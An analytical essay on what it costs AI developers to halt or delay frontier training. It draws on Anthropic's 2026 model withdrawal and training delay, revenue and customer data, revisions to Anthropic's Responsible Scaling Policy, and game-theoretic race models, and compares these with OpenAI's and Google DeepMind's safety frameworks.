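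Investors haven't seemed unhappy so far. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range it had announced two days earlier, and they opened 34% higher on 19 November, as EconoTimes reported. By then, the delay of more than a month had been public for over three weeks. Investors may have approved of it, or just thought a month unimportant for a company growing so fast. A delay that threatened that growth would test their patience much more.

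Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to look as normal as possible. As he reads it, Anthropic wouldn't slow the frontier on its own, and its business plan depends on AI that helps build its own successors. The November delay is some evidence that Anthropic would slow down on its own, since no other company had to agree to it. But the delay applied to only one run, and Anthropic still wants any broader slowdown to cover the whole industry.

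### Anthropic's position and its critics

Before its 31 August post about its own pauses, Anthropic had argued that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as the company followed its safeguards, Axios reports. The summer pause was a response to weak security and monitoring, not to a new level of capability, so it doesn't strictly contradict this argument. But the argument depended on the safeguards working in practice, and in the post Anthropic acknowledged "a failure of operational security" and two problems with how its models behaved.

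The company's position then changed quickly. The same post called for the industry to adopt a way of slowing down together as soon as possible. Less than two weeks later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks has time to keep up. He still considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable".

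Adler's complaint that the companies' pauses were ad hoc applied to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. Roon, a popular commentator who is widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but wanted the next one to come before an incident, Nolan reports. By Amodei's account, the November delay did. Adler's complaint still applies to it, because Anthropic alone chose its length and will decide whether its progress by January is good enough.

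Other critics think six weeks is far too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

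RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then make a bad outcome more likely. On the same numbers, if Anthropic has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. A six-week delay that reduced its chance of being first to 40% would lower the overall chance to 68%. To make up for that, the safety work done in those six weeks would have to raise the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic is first from 80% to 85%.

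No one knows whether six weeks of work could do that, and the 80% and 60% are hypothetical. The calculation also leaves out any benefit to rivals, who could copy Anthropic's safety methods and so raise the 60%.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) doubts that Anthropic will have time for delays. CA23 believes the company intends to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to pause and work on alignment, but expects that lead to be less than a month by then. A delay as long as the one in November would use up all of it, unless rivals slowed down too.

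## The June 2026 withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. It withdrew them on 12 June to comply with American export controls and restored them on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, according to an Anthropic notice quoted in Willison (2026). The withdrawal interrupted a product, not a training run, so it is only a proxy for a halt that delays a model. It is still useful because Anthropic's customers went 19 days without its best models, and payment companies published figures on what businesses bought during that time.

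The two models had the same underlying design. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to organisations Anthropic had vetted, as Quartz reported. The US government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

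### What customers did

Ramp, an expense management company, tracks the share of its American customers that pay for each developer's AI. In June, the month of the withdrawal, Anthropic's share rose by 1.4 percentage points and OpenAI's barely changed, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*. The table combines Ramp's monthly figures for 2026. Ramp sometimes revises earlier months, so the reported changes don't always match the differences between the monthly levels.

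| Month | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41% (+2.5) | 39.5% (roughly flat) | |
| June | 42.4% (+1.4) | 39.5% (−0.1) | Fable 5 withdrawn for 19 days |
| July | 43.5% (+1.1) | 39.7% (+0.2) | Fable 5 restored, GPT-5.6 released |
| August | 43.8% (+0.3) | 39.8% (+0.1) | OpenAI discloses a training halt |
| September | 43.8% (+0.3) | 40.6% (+1.1) | Astra released |
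| October | 44.8% (+1.1) | 40.6% (flat) | |

Anthropic gained fewer customers in June than in May, and fewer still in July, when Fable 5 was back, so the slowdown looks more like a trend than an effect of the withdrawal. There is no sign that businesses left for OpenAI.

These figures count a business as a customer however little it spends. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* measures spending on Slash's payment cards and shows a much worse June. Total spending on AI fell by 39% from May, then more than doubled in July. Anthropic's share was 48% in June and 68% in July. If customers had moved their Fable 5 budgets to OpenAI, total spending should have held steady in June, so the drop suggests that they waited. However, Slash warns that a few large bills can move its numbers, and Fable 5 sold too little in July to explain a jump that large.

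Foreign customers had more reason to leave, since the order targeted them. Fortune (2026) suggested during the withdrawal that they might gradually switch to models from their own countries. Ramp's data cover only American businesses, so they can't show whether this happened.

### What the withdrawal cost in sales

Anthropic's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) reports that growth weakened in June, largely because of the withdrawal, and then rebounded. Revenue still grew by an average of about 18% a month from May to July.

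A rough estimate of the lost sales is possible from what Fable 5 earned once it was back. In its first month or so, it made up 11.4% of what businesses spent on Anthropic's models, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*. Halfway between the May and July figures, Anthropic was earning about $153 million a day:

> $153 million × 11% × 19 days ≈ $320 million

This estimate assumes that customers bought nothing in place of Fable 5, which cost about twice as much per token as Anthropic's Opus models. If customers gave all the same work to Opus, Anthropic lost only half as much, about $160 million, or 1.4% of its revenue for the quarter. Even that may be too high. The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5* reported that most subscribers could use the model at no extra charge until 22 June, so they wouldn't have paid more for it during over half the withdrawal.

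The effect on investors' expectations was also mostly temporary. In *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch compared its predictions from before and after the order. Its central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, partly because the company's programming tool, Claude Code, ran on models that the order didn't affect. Its pessimistic forecast for Anthropic's stock market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion when the government lifted the order. FutureSearch attributed the remaining loss to the precedent, since investors now knew that the government could switch off Anthropic's best product. A developer that chose to delay a model might not suffer that loss, though investors might wonder when it would delay another.

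### Slower growth in the third quarter

Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17.0 billion, after growing about 144% in the second, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. An early figure, reported in mid-October by Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, was $16.8 billion. The withdrawal could have slowed third-quarter growth only by causing a lasting loss of customers, because almost all of it fell in the second quarter and Fable 5 was back on the first day of the third. If anything, the sales lost in June made third-quarter growth look faster.

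The slowdown also came too late for the June withdrawal to explain it. The July figure and the quarter's total imply that revenue grew by only about 4% a month in August and September. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) puts the increase in Anthropic's quarterly revenue at $6.84 billion in the second quarter and $5.40 billion in the third, a difference of $1.44 billion.

Lower prices explain much of this. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and discounts had reduced its growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, or 42% of the shortfall. Prices were falling across the market. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the average price of a million tokens had dropped 41% since March, and that some businesses had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

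Engineers' August holidays may also have reduced spending. SaaStr doubts that this explains much, because spending over Christmas fell by only about 20% for two weeks, or 3% of a quarter's total. Still, a summer dip of that size would have cost Anthropic about $500 million. Together with the price cuts, it would account for $1.1 billion of the $1.44 billion.

Other causes are therefore possible, and some overlap with price. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July at a much lower price than Fable 5, and Anthropic may have cut its prices to compete. Mowshowitz, who mainly blames the models, writes that people disliked Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

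Data retention was a problem for Fable 5 in particular. Anthropic kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, and some businesses presumably can't accept that for confidential work. Hammond's article attributes the retention rules to the Trump administration, but Anthropic's statement of 12 June describes them as its own policy, with "real costs for us with customers". If the policy was Anthropic's own, Fable 5 sold less partly because of a safety measure unrelated to the delay.

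### OpenAI's August halt as a comparison

OpenAI's experience seems to show that a halt costs very little commercially. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer, released Astra in September, and gained more business customers that month than in the previous three months combined.

The halt came late in Astra's development, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when the model would have come out without it. If the release would have been in August, OpenAI lost several weeks of sales that don't appear in any statistic. Customers won't notice the delay to OpenAI's largest planned run until the model from that run is due. Because Anthropic paused some training that summer too, the case is weak evidence of what would happen to a company that stopped alone.

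The June case has almost the opposite weaknesses. Its dates are exact, but customers knew that Fable 5 existed and had reason to expect it back, so they had stronger grounds for waiting than customers of an unfinished model would. On the other hand, Anthropic removed Fable 5 without warning from people who had just started to use it, which is more annoying than a late release. Neither case comes close to isolating the effect of a delay, which would require comparing two similar developers that released similar models at similar prices, one of them late.

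### How long a lead lasts

A delay costs more when the developer's lead is short, and in 2026 the leading companies released models only weeks apart. Two companies released four major models in less than four months: Fable 5 on 9 June, GPT-5.6 in July, Anthropic's Opus 5 on 24 July and Astra in September. A developer that delays by six weeks can expect its main rival to release a model in the meantime.

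Fable 5 was released between 22 and 52 days before GPT-5.6, depending on when in July GPT-5.6 came out. The withdrawal took up 19 of those days, so Fable 5 lost between 37% and 86% of its time without a new rival. If OpenAI's next model had been a year away, the same 19 days would have been about 5% of that time.

The commercial lead has also changed hands, though less often than models come out. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic first passed OpenAI in business customers in April 2026. Ramp's later figures are higher for both companies and show Anthropic moving ahead in May, according to AI Directory. Anthropic kept that lead through October. It also took the lead in revenue in the second quarter, with $11.6 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

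In September, Anthropic led OpenAI by 3.2 percentage points, but OpenAI was gaining about 0.9 points a month and would have caught up in less than four months at that pace. Then in October, Anthropic's lead grew again. One good or bad month can change this estimate completely, so it's a poor basis for deciding whether a company can tolerate a six-week delay.

A third strong rival may soon emerge. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026), Ramp's lead economist, reports that the share of businesses paying SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%. A third strong rival would make it more likely that at least one competitor releases a model during a delay.

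Having the best model seems to matter less for sales than it used to. Ramp considered Fable 5 the most capable model on the market in July, yet businesses spent about three and a half times as much on the cheaper Opus 4.8, according to Ramp figures reproduced in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) took Fable 5's stalled share as a sign that customers no longer switch automatically to the newest model. "Most people don't need to operate at the frontier," Miles Clements, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, told Hammond. The investor Tunguz expects each new leading model to move less of the market than the one before, because the improvements are getting smaller.

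If that's right, delaying the most capable model by a few weeks costs less in sales than developers fear. But developers also value the lead because the best model attracts researchers and can speed up work on the next one.

### How easily customers switch

Moretti (2026), who writes for Ramp, describes the costs of switching between AI developers as minimal, which lets a developer grow very fast and lose its customers just as fast. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of American card payments in which Mark Egan and colleagues found that people who pay for AI often cancel or change provider.

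Businesses seem to be steadier. According to Ramp (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers a month early in the year, and about 79% of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI. A customer that pays both can move its work to the other one and back without signing anything, so it may never show up as a lost customer. In July, Slash found that only 15.4% of software companies and startups that spent a meaningful amount used both. Ramp counts any payment, while Slash requires at least $100 a month or three transactions, so both could be right if many businesses keep a small second subscription.

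A tool built around a model can retain customers better than the model itself. Bratton's *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* describes how many companies moved to Claude Code within a few months around the start of 2026, and how rivals now struggle to displace it. Those customers could keep using Claude Code without Fable 5, which probably helped Anthropic in June.

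About 1% of the businesses on Ramp account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of them are in technology, finance and technical services. They watch the same benchmarks, so they could easily all reach the same conclusion about a late model. If they left, a developer could lose much of its revenue while its customer count hardly changed.

### Finished models and lost research

A developer that already has a stronger, unreleased model can sell it while training is stopped, and customers may not notice a gap. OpenAI had Astra to release in September. Fable 5 was already finished when it was withdrawn in June, and Anthropic restored it within a day of getting permission. After a training halt, a developer still has to finish training the model and test it.

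A model held in reserve loses value as rivals improve, and it doesn't help if it has the safety problem that caused the halt.

If a company's engineers use a finished model to write code and run experiments, delaying its release to customers needn't slow their research, but halting training does because the better model doesn't exist yet. The June order fell between these cases because Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access to the finished models.

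This matters more if each model helps to build the next. Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, claims that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models do this. The effect of a delay then depends on how much each new model speeds up research compared with the one before. If it makes research *s* times as fast and arrives *D* weeks late, researchers work at the old speed for those weeks, and the next model is late too:

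> delay to the next model = *D* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With a six-week delay (*D*) and a model that makes research 20% faster (*s* = 1.2), the next model is one week late. The model after that is late by a sixth of a week, and so on. The delays total *s* × *D*, or 7.2 weeks. If each model doubled the speed of research, the next would be three weeks late, and the total would be 12 weeks. The lost time compounds, but at modest speed-ups most of the loss is still the original six weeks. This assumes that each model brings the same speed-up. If later models bring bigger ones, the later delays are longer.

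### The cost of a six-week delay

Suppose a developer earns $100 million a day and a new model would increase that by 10%. If a halt delays the model by six weeks, the developer loses $420 million in sales.

In the best case, customers only postpone their purchases. The developer then gets its $420 million six weeks late, which costs it about $5 million if it borrows at 10% a year. Customers who pay by use are unlikely to make up for all their missed purchases, because a company that answered its customers' emails with an older model in June won't answer them again in August. If customers make up for none of them, the developer loses the full $420 million.

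Now suppose that 2% of customers, who account for 2% of revenue, also leave for a rival. At the normal cancellation rate of 4% a month, they would have stayed another 25 months on average. The developer loses $2 million a day over those 25 months, or about $1.5 billion.

Finally, suppose the delay also slows research, and each week a later model is late costs as much as a week of the first delay. The total loss is then *s* times as large.

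| Effect of the six-week delay | Total loss of revenue |
|---|---|
| Customers buy later and make up for everything | $5 million |
| Customers never make up for the missing purchases | $420 million |
| 2% of customers also leave for good | $1.9 billion |
| Later models are also late, and each speeds up research by 20% | $2.3 billion |
| Later models are also late, and each doubles the speed of research | $3.9 billion |

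Losing customers adds more to the cost than anything else in the table, unless each model speeds up research enormously. The assumption that customers will leave also has the least evidence behind it. Anthropic gained business customers in the month it withdrew its best model, so the June case fits the first two rows better than the others. Because switching is easy, customers who leave may also come back for the next good model. If the lost 2% returned after four months, their departure would cost the developer about $240 million instead of $1.5 billion.

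## Anthropic's promise to pause training, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic made the best-known promise by an AI developer to halt training under certain conditions. Keeping such a promise means accepting the economic and competitive costs of stopping if those conditions occur. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals.

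### The promise of 2023

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and set safeguards for each. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to proposals from the British government, Anthropic said that perhaps the most notable part of the policy was the commitment to pause scaling, or delay new models, whenever their capabilities outran the company's ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

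Such a halt would last until the safeguards were ready, however long that took. The promise was cheap while the dangerous levels were far off, but it became more expensive as they came closer and the company grew:

> expected cost of the promise = chance that the halting condition occurs × cost of the halt

Suppose a young developer promises to pause training and sees a 2% chance each year of a halt that would cost it $50 million. The promise has an expected cost of $1 million a year. If the chance later rises to 30% and the halt would cost $1.9 billion, as in the six-week example where 2% of customers leave, the expected cost rises to $570 million a year.

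The policy always had an exception for the conduct of rivals, which Anthropic widened over time. Williams and Freund trace its wording in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it would also press the US government to regulate.

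Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The 2025 version opens with the same sentence. The exception to this commitment was in a footnote.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that sentence. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

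Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, such as filters against requests for help with biological weapons. The more expensive future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic had concluded some of its old commitments would be prohibitively costly to meet alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from an implied duty to pause.

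The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic was a poor judge of this subjective question because one answer could have cost it a lot of money, though nothing suggests that it got the answer wrong.

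### Commitments that depend on competitors

The new policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. These requirements apply to "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Duty to delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
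| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | safeguards at least as good as theirs | yes, until it matches them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | a significant effort to match it | not necessarily |

Anthropic's duty to delay lasts only while it has a significant lead. The policy doesn't define "significant", so Anthropic has to decide how much of its lead it can give up. If it were six months ahead and considered anything over two months significant, it could delay for four months. The duty would then end, even if Anthropic still couldn't show that the model was safe.

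Neither duty applies in a close race where some competitors have weak safeguards. That is probably the most dangerous situation, and it's also the most likely one because the leading American companies are only a few months apart. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them, but now it starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

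### Changes since February

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, effective from 8 July. The commitments in the table are the same, but since April the text above them has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Anthropic described this as a clarification, because it had always been free to pause. The statement does not oblige Anthropic to pause, since the company could consider doing so and decide against it.

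The definition of a highly capable model has changed more. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Progress must be double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, so it isn't enough for AI to keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

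Anthropic may be close to this threshold. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI explained much of the increase, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The policy concerns capabilities overall, so METR's estimate doesn't establish whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary from the day Anthropic's shares began trading.

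Even if that part was the threshold for automated research, Anthropic would have to delay only if it also had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a similar model, or strong evidence that all such competitors were safe. Either would be hard to produce about OpenAI.

The policy may soon cover the speed of development as well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in a 19 October roadmap that rules against releasing dangerous models might also need to address the pace of research, and that it plans a proposal by 15 January 2027. The proposal concerns public policy, so it may not commit Anthropic to halting anything.

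### Whether stopping alone helps anyone

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer stops to build safeguards while others continue without them, the least careful companies set the pace of development. The careful developer falls behind and loses its influence over the industry and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The world could then be less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic wrote in February and again in July that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

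This argument holds only if rivals are less careful than the developer that stops and close enough to overtake it, and if the halt is long. A developer that stops for two weeks keeps its ability to do safety research and may do more of it during the halt. The argument is much stronger for a halt of a year, which the old policy could have required.

Lawfare points out that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, though at least some of them must be wrong. Its example is a 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused, because none could be confident that the others would.

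Anthropic and OpenAI both now say that the decision shouldn't be theirs alone. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop AI development, and OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amodei wrote in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which implies that a developer that slows down alone would lose it.

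Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's presence in the race also makes others go faster. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, and that Anthropic could still push other companies to raise their safety standards from second place, though less strongly. If so, falling behind would do less harm than the argument suggests, and might slow the race a little.

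### Criticism of the rewrite, and its defence

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic dropped its promise when it might soon have had to keep it. A promise to halt is useful only if it can make a company do something it otherwise wouldn't. Williams and Freund add that the old promise put more of Anthropic's reputation at stake. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a pause would have been a believable sign that the danger was serious. If Anthropic instead admits a high risk in a report and justifies going ahead, it won't get the same reaction.

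The change also gives people less reason to trust any developer's promises. Many thought the duty to pause was binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. At least 11 other companies have published similar policies, many modelled on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken theirs without offering anything in return.

Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would have kept the promise. They describe three choices: pause and fall behind; keep the promise but use the exception for rivals, which would have given Anthropic a reason to play down the risk its own models added; or drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last, and became more positive about the new policy as they studied it.

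Anthropic now mainly offers a risk report every three to six months instead. The report covers some unreleased models that staff use internally, and must explain why the benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the danger anyway, its board and the independent trust that can elect most of the board must both approve the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues among other things that expected harm from known misalignment is low. It also lists weaknesses in that argument, such as the possibility that a model's capabilities change suddenly as it gets bigger.

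These reports make Anthropic more open, but the company still writes them itself. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. Readers can learn from a report that Anthropic considers a model risky, but they can't use it to make the company stop training.

A developer could also keep a duty to halt but limit its cost, for example by promising to stop for up to four weeks whatever its rivals do, and for longer only if they stop too. Anthropic's new policy has no such unconditional commitment, although the company accepted halts of roughly this length later in the year.

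### When a developer halts alone

A purely self-interested developer halts if it expects to lose more by continuing than by stopping:

> halt alone if *p* × *b* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the halt would prevent a harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *b* is the developer's share of it, and *C* is the cost of halting. In these terms, Anthropic's argument is that *p* is smaller if a rival could cause the same harm anyway, because the halt then prevents less of it.

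Suppose an AI system could cause $10 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The developer can't lose more than it is worth, so it bears at most 5% of the harm. If a six-week halt would remove a 0.1% chance of this damage, it would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, but only $500 million of that would fall on the developer. The halt costs $1.9 billion, so the developer continues, even though the expected harm is more than five times the cost of the halt.

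The developer would halt only if the chance were above 0.38%. For society as a whole, a halt is worth the cost if the chance is above 0.019%, which is 20 times lower. In general, the developer's threshold is 1/*b* times society's, because the developer counts all of the cost but only a fraction *b* of the harm. The true gap is probably wider, because some of the developer's cost is revenue that customers pay to a rival instead, which isn't a loss to society.

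Liability laws and insurance can raise *b* for moderate harms, but they do little to raise it when the harm exceeds the company's value. A developer whose leaders care about other people may also act as if *b* were higher. Anthropic's legal form allows its directors to act this way.

A public promise adds another term, the loss *R* that the developer suffers if people see it break its word:

> halt alone if *p* × *b* × *H* + *R* > *C*

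In the example, the developer would stop only if *R* were at least $1.4 billion in lost staff, customers and goodwill. A vague promise or one with a broad exception has a low *R*, because the company can deny breaking it. Anthropic removed most of this pressure on itself when it dropped its promise. Defenders of the rewrite are in effect claiming that *R* was already too small to matter.

### Two developers

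The problem is worse with two developers, because each one's halt benefits the other. Suppose each developer that continues training creates an expected loss of $1.2 billion for itself and another $1.2 billion for its rival, for example because a serious accident would lead governments to restrict both. A halt costs $0.4 billion in delayed sales. If only one developer halts, customers worth another $1.5 billion move to its rival. Halting alone therefore costs $1.9 billion, as before. In billions of dollars, the results are:

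| | B halts | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: −0.4, B: −0.4 | A: −3.1, B: +0.3 |
| **A continues** | A: +0.3, B: −3.1 | A: −2.4, B: −2.4 |

If B halts, A gains $0.3 billion by continuing and loses $0.4 billion by halting. If B continues, A loses $2.4 billion by continuing and $3.1 billion by halting. A therefore continues whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both continue and each loses $2.4 billion. If both had halted, each would have lost only $0.4 billion.

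This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies. Even a sincere agreement between A and B wouldn't be enough on its own, because each would still gain $0.7 billion by secretly breaking it.

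The result depends heavily on how many customers leave. Halting reduces a developer's own expected loss by $1.2 billion and costs it $0.4 billion in sales. If the customers who would leave are worth less than the $0.8 billion difference, each developer halts whatever the other does, and there is no dilemma. On the assumptions of the six-week example, $0.8 billion is the value of about 1% of customers. Anthropic gained business customers in June while its best models were unavailable, which suggests that a developer might well lose fewer than 1% in a short halt. It would probably lose more in a long halt during which a rival released a clearly better model.

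### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models a race among any number of teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster.

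A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it dislikes losing. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, even their own, and that every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely. No team can then gain by changing its choice once all of them have chosen this safety level:

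> safety = maximum capability ÷ (number of teams × enmity), but never more than 1

If teams know everyone's capabilities, what matters is the leader's lead over the runner-up. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where the runner-up would be tempted to cut its own and win:

> leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, but never more than 1

With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.4. To overtake the leader, the runner-up would need a safety level below 0.2, so its expected payoff would be less than 0.2. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5. That gives it an expected payoff of 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake.

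The table uses an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1. It gives the chance of disaster, averaged over the possible capabilities:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | 50% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. When nobody knows the teams' capabilities, each team in a larger race has a smaller chance of winning, so it loses less by making its own AI riskier. When everybody knows them, the gap between the two best teams tends to shrink as more teams join. There are exceptions. For example, if each team knows only its own capability and enmity is just 0.1, adding a third team raises the winner's average safety level from 0.61 to 0.63, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable and can take more precautions and still win.

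More surprisingly, information about rivals' capabilities also adds danger. A team that knows it is just behind the leader can win by cutting its precautions slightly, and the leader has to respond. Without that knowledge, the same cut would improve the team's chance of winning only a little. This may matter for AI companies, which publish benchmark scores and follow each other's releases closely. However, the model doesn't include information about whether a rival's safeguards work, which evaluators can provide.

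The model supports Anthropic's emphasis on a significant lead, because a developer with a big lead can be careful without falling behind. It also shows the weakness of a promise that depends on that lead, because the leader in the model takes no safety precautions when the top teams are level.

The model leaves out a lot, though. The race happens once, so a team can't halt, fix a problem and resume. No small accidents happen before a disaster, so teams get no warning. Teams have no customers, rent or debts, and can't share safety research or make binding agreements. They know exactly how dangerous their AI is, while real developers' estimates differ by large factors. The model also excludes everyone outside the race, so it leaves out most of the harm that makes a self-interested developer halt too rarely.

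### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains the clearest duty to halt. For "high" capabilities, it requires safeguards before release. For "critical" ones, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what they should be. The company can resume once it has worked out a suitable standard and applied it, so a halt could be brief or very long.

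OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a model with high or critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. It has to confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain better than the rival's. This condition limits a race to the bottom, but it requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards.

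Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 is looser. When a model approaches a dangerous capability level, the company draws up a response plan, which may include pausing release or further development if the available safeguards aren't sufficient. Google DeepMind also states that some measures protect society only if all relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption of the framework may depend on whether others do something similar.

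| Developer | When it must halt development | What a rival's conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 2023 to February 2026 | when its safeguards lag behind its models' capabilities | Anthropic may lower its safeguards |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | if it has a significant lead, or if all close rivals are safe and it isn't | whether it has any duty to delay |
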